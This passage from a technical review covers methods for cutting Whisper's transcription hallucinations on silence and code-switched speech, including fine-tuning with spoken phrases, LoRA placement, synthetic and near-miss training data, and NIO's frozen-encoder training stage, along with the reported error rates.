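Adding the spoken phrases lowered the share of speechless clips transcribed as containing words in 31 of the 33 pairs, raised phrase recovery in 32 and lowered multilingual CER in 31. Across all 33 pairs, the median changes were −11.8 points, +18.6 points and −0.107 respectively, and the median change in English WER was zero. The consistency of the result over so many settings is strong evidence that the second mix is better than the first.

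Zolkepli also reports that the model trained with spoken phrases was quieter in all 30 pairs where both models kept English WER at or under 4.0%, which the paper calls the only range anybody would ship. This result does not cover the model that Zolkepli recommends, whose English WER is 4.1%. In that pair, the model trained without spoken phrases was quieter, though its phrase recovery rules it out anyway.

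It is less clear why the phrases help. The idea is to use Whisper's own stock phrases, but these are also speech in many languages, added to a mix whose other speech was mostly Malay. Ordinary sentences in the same languages might have protected the model just as well. Zolkepli regards lowering the blank share as part of how the method works, and ordinary sentences would have lowered it too. A third mix, with ordinary sentences in place of the stock phrases, would settle the question, but the experiment did not include one.

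Training loss, the score that training is meant to lower, can mislead anyone who repeats the work. The models trained without spoken phrases had a lower loss but performed worse. Among the LoRA runs, their median loss was 0.322, against 0.621 for the models trained with spoken phrases. Blank transcripts are easy to predict, so a training mix with many of them gives a low loss even when the model is poor.

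Second, where the matrices are added matters more than how many are added. Each Whisper layer has attention parts and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately. When the training data included spoken phrases, adapting the feed-forward part as well as attention made the model write words on fewer clips without speech in all 15 comparisons. A small version with 14.4 million trainable parameters wrote words on 69.5% of these clips, while an attention-only version with 62.9 million did so on 89.6%. This seems at odds with Calm-Whisper, where training a few attention heads was enough. However, Wang and colleagues trained only on blank clips, used a different training schedule and tested on different sounds, so both results may be right.

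The training reduced multilingual accuracy. The recommended model's CER rose from 0.305 to 0.398, and none of the 66 runs matched the original model (the best reached 0.381). Zolkepli suggests that the runs may have been too short, since each covered roughly a third of the data, but has not trained for longer. English WER barely changed in most runs, so a developer who tested only in English would not notice the drop in multilingual accuracy.

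Several limits apply to the headline figures:

- The silence test has 42 clips, so 2.4% is a single clip and the fall from 61.9% is a fall from 26 clips to one.
- Zolkepli picked the best of many models by its scores on the benchmark, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic.
- Zolkepli found many of the clips without speech by running large-v3, so almost any change to the model would look like an improvement on its 99.9%. The comparisons within pairs are more trustworthy.
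- About half of the speech examples are synthetic. Only a quarter are real conversation, all in the dialect of Sarawak, a state in Malaysian Borneo.
- Large-v3 had itself filtered the synthetic clips, so its phrase recovery of 69.8% is probably a little high, and the improvement on it a little understated.
- There is one author, who works for Scicom, a Malaysian company whose own synthesiser made some of the clips. Zolkepli has released the benchmark and the synthetic speech, so others can check the results.

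The paper also gives no error rate for the retrained models on its real Malaysian speech, where people mix languages. It does not show whether the training changes how Whisper handles code-switching.

### Training on mixed speech

Other researchers have greatly improved Whisper's accuracy by training it directly on code-switched speech. For *HiKE* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 13 bilingual speakers recorded 1,121 sentences, either Korean with some English or English with some Korean. The team then trained Whisper medium on two other kinds of material: natural speech with English words and phrases mixed in, from a Korean government collection, and synthetic speech made by joining a Korean recording to an English one. The table gives the mixed error rate (MER) by the size of the switch.

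| Training | Single words | Phrases | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 33.6% | 17.9% |
| Natural mixed speech | 9.9% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Joined recordings | 21.0% | 27.6% | 7.5% |
| Both | 22.6% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

Joined recordings are easy to make, because plenty of single-language speech exists. They helped most with switches between whole sentences, which they resemble and where large-v3 often dropped a language on spliced clips. However, only 57 of the test sentences are of this kind. Adding the joined recordings to the natural ones more than doubled the error rate on single words.

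Speech synthesis can also add new voices to the training data. Yeo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation*, trained a synthesiser on SEAME, a collection of Mandarin-English conversations, and used it to generate new recordings of the same transcripts. Large-v3 trained on 100 hours of the real recordings had an MER of 12.1% on one part of the test set and 17.8% on the other. Adding 100 hours of synthetic speech in the original speakers' voices lowered these to 11.1% and 17.0%, and using randomly chosen voices instead lowered them to 10.1% and 16.0%. The words were the same each time, so the improvement came from training on more voices. Training on synthetic speech alone worked less well than training on real recordings, with 200 hours of it giving 12.2% and 18.5%.

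Ordinary training raises the probability of the right transcript but doesn't single out the wrong transcripts that the model is likely to produce. *Contrastive Training with LLM-generated Near-Misses for Robust Code-Switching Speech Recognition* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds these likely errors to training. In a Vietnamese medical sentence, for example, Whisper turned the English word "reductase" into "reduc tây giờ", which spells out a similar sound as Vietnamese words. The researchers collected such errors from Whisper's alternative transcripts and used a language model to generate more. They kept only errors that Whisper rated nearly as probable as its best transcript and that sounded close to the right word but looked different in writing.

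If *S* is the average log-probability per token that Whisper gives a transcript, the extra training loss is

−log [ exp *S*(right) / (exp *S*(right) + ∑ exp *S*(near-miss)) ]

The loss is small when Whisper scores the right transcript well above the wrong ones. If the right transcript scores −0.5 and a single near-miss scores slightly higher, at −0.4, the loss is 0.74. If training moves the scores to −0.3 and −1.0, the loss falls to 0.40.

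Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered Whisper small's WER from 16.67% to 14.06% on Mandarin-English sentences and from 24.72% to 21.87% on Vietnamese-English medical speech. The error rate at the embedded words (PIER) also fell by two to three percentage points on both datasets.

Training text may matter as much as training audio. In *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the text and the accent of synthetic Mandarin-English speech separately, and concluded that grammar and word choice affect accuracy more than accent does. They therefore prompted a language model to write mixed sentences by keeping a Mandarin sentence largely intact, limiting the amount of English, and inserting English content words only where the Mandarin grammar allowed. They also compared changes to the recogniser's design. Giving each language its own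 encoder more than doubled recognition time, while training the model to also label the language of the speech barely slowed recognition.

None of the Korean, SEAME and near-miss studies counts hallucinations. Paik and colleagues describe them as repeated or excessive text that is not in the audio, and say they were markedly more common in mixed speech than in single-language speech, but give no rate before or after training. The near-miss method targets mishearings, since every wrong transcript it learns from has to sound like the right one. MER could fall whether the model invented fewer sentences or more. All three studies tested only recordings of speech, so they cannot show whether training on mixed speech changes what Whisper writes during a pause.

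### Keeping a language model from reshaping the encoder

The NIO team counted hallucinations on mixed speech in recognisers that use a large language model as the decoder. Xie and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual way of building such systems, in which developers train an encoder, connect it to a language model through a small adaptor, and then train everything together. In that last stage, gradients from the language model reach the encoder and may train it to represent likely meanings at the expense of sounds.

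They tested for this drift by measuring how much information the encoder's vectors carry about speech sounds, and how much they carry about meaning that the sounds do not explain. In FireRedASR, a Chinese recogniser, joint training reduced the information about sounds and increased the information about meaning. In Voxtral, whose encoder comes from Whisper, joint training changed neither by much, so drift does not always happen. Xie and colleagues see the opposite weakness in Voxtral, where the encoder leaves the language model too much work.

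Their training differs from the usual recipe in two main ways. First, the encoder learns to predict phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, instead of characters. This ties its vectors to sounds, many of which occur in both Mandarin and English. Second, before joint training, the adaptor and the language model learn to use the output of a frozen copy of the encoder. The encoder itself keeps training separately, and a fresh copy replaces the frozen one whenever the two differ enough. The team tested the recogniser with and without this frozen stage.

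| Measure | Frozen stage | Mandarin | Chinese dialects | English | Mandarin-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | No | 0.005% | 0.198% | 0.014% | 0.356% |
| Hallucination rate | Yes | 0.003% | 0.122% | 0.007% | 0.261% |
| Recognition error rate | No | 2.08% | 11.47% | 3.79% | 9.11% |
| Recognition error rate | Yes | 1.93% | 10.42% | 3.34% | 8.39% |

Hallucinations and recognition errors both fell, whereas the edits to large-v3's activations raised its English error rate. On mixed speech, about one fewer clip in a thousand contained a hallucination. The team's strict counting rule misses most short hallucinations, so the real reduction could be larger or smaller. They did not repeat the count without phoneme training, so the table is evidence only for the frozen stage.

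This method also builds a new recogniser rather than repairing an existing one. The team trained on 560,000 hours of speech, close to the 680,000 that OpenAI used for the original Whisper.

For NIM4-ASR, Xie and colleagues kept these stages and added an easier step that other developers could copy. They took 20% of the clean training clips, added up to a second of silence before and after the speech, and laid noise over the whole clip, leaving the transcript unchanged. The model learns to output nothing for the noisy edges while still transcribing the speech between them, without needing any blank transcripts. This should be less likely than training on noise alone to produce a model that outputs nothing even when someone is speaking. The team credits the step with reducing hallucinations but does not report results without it.
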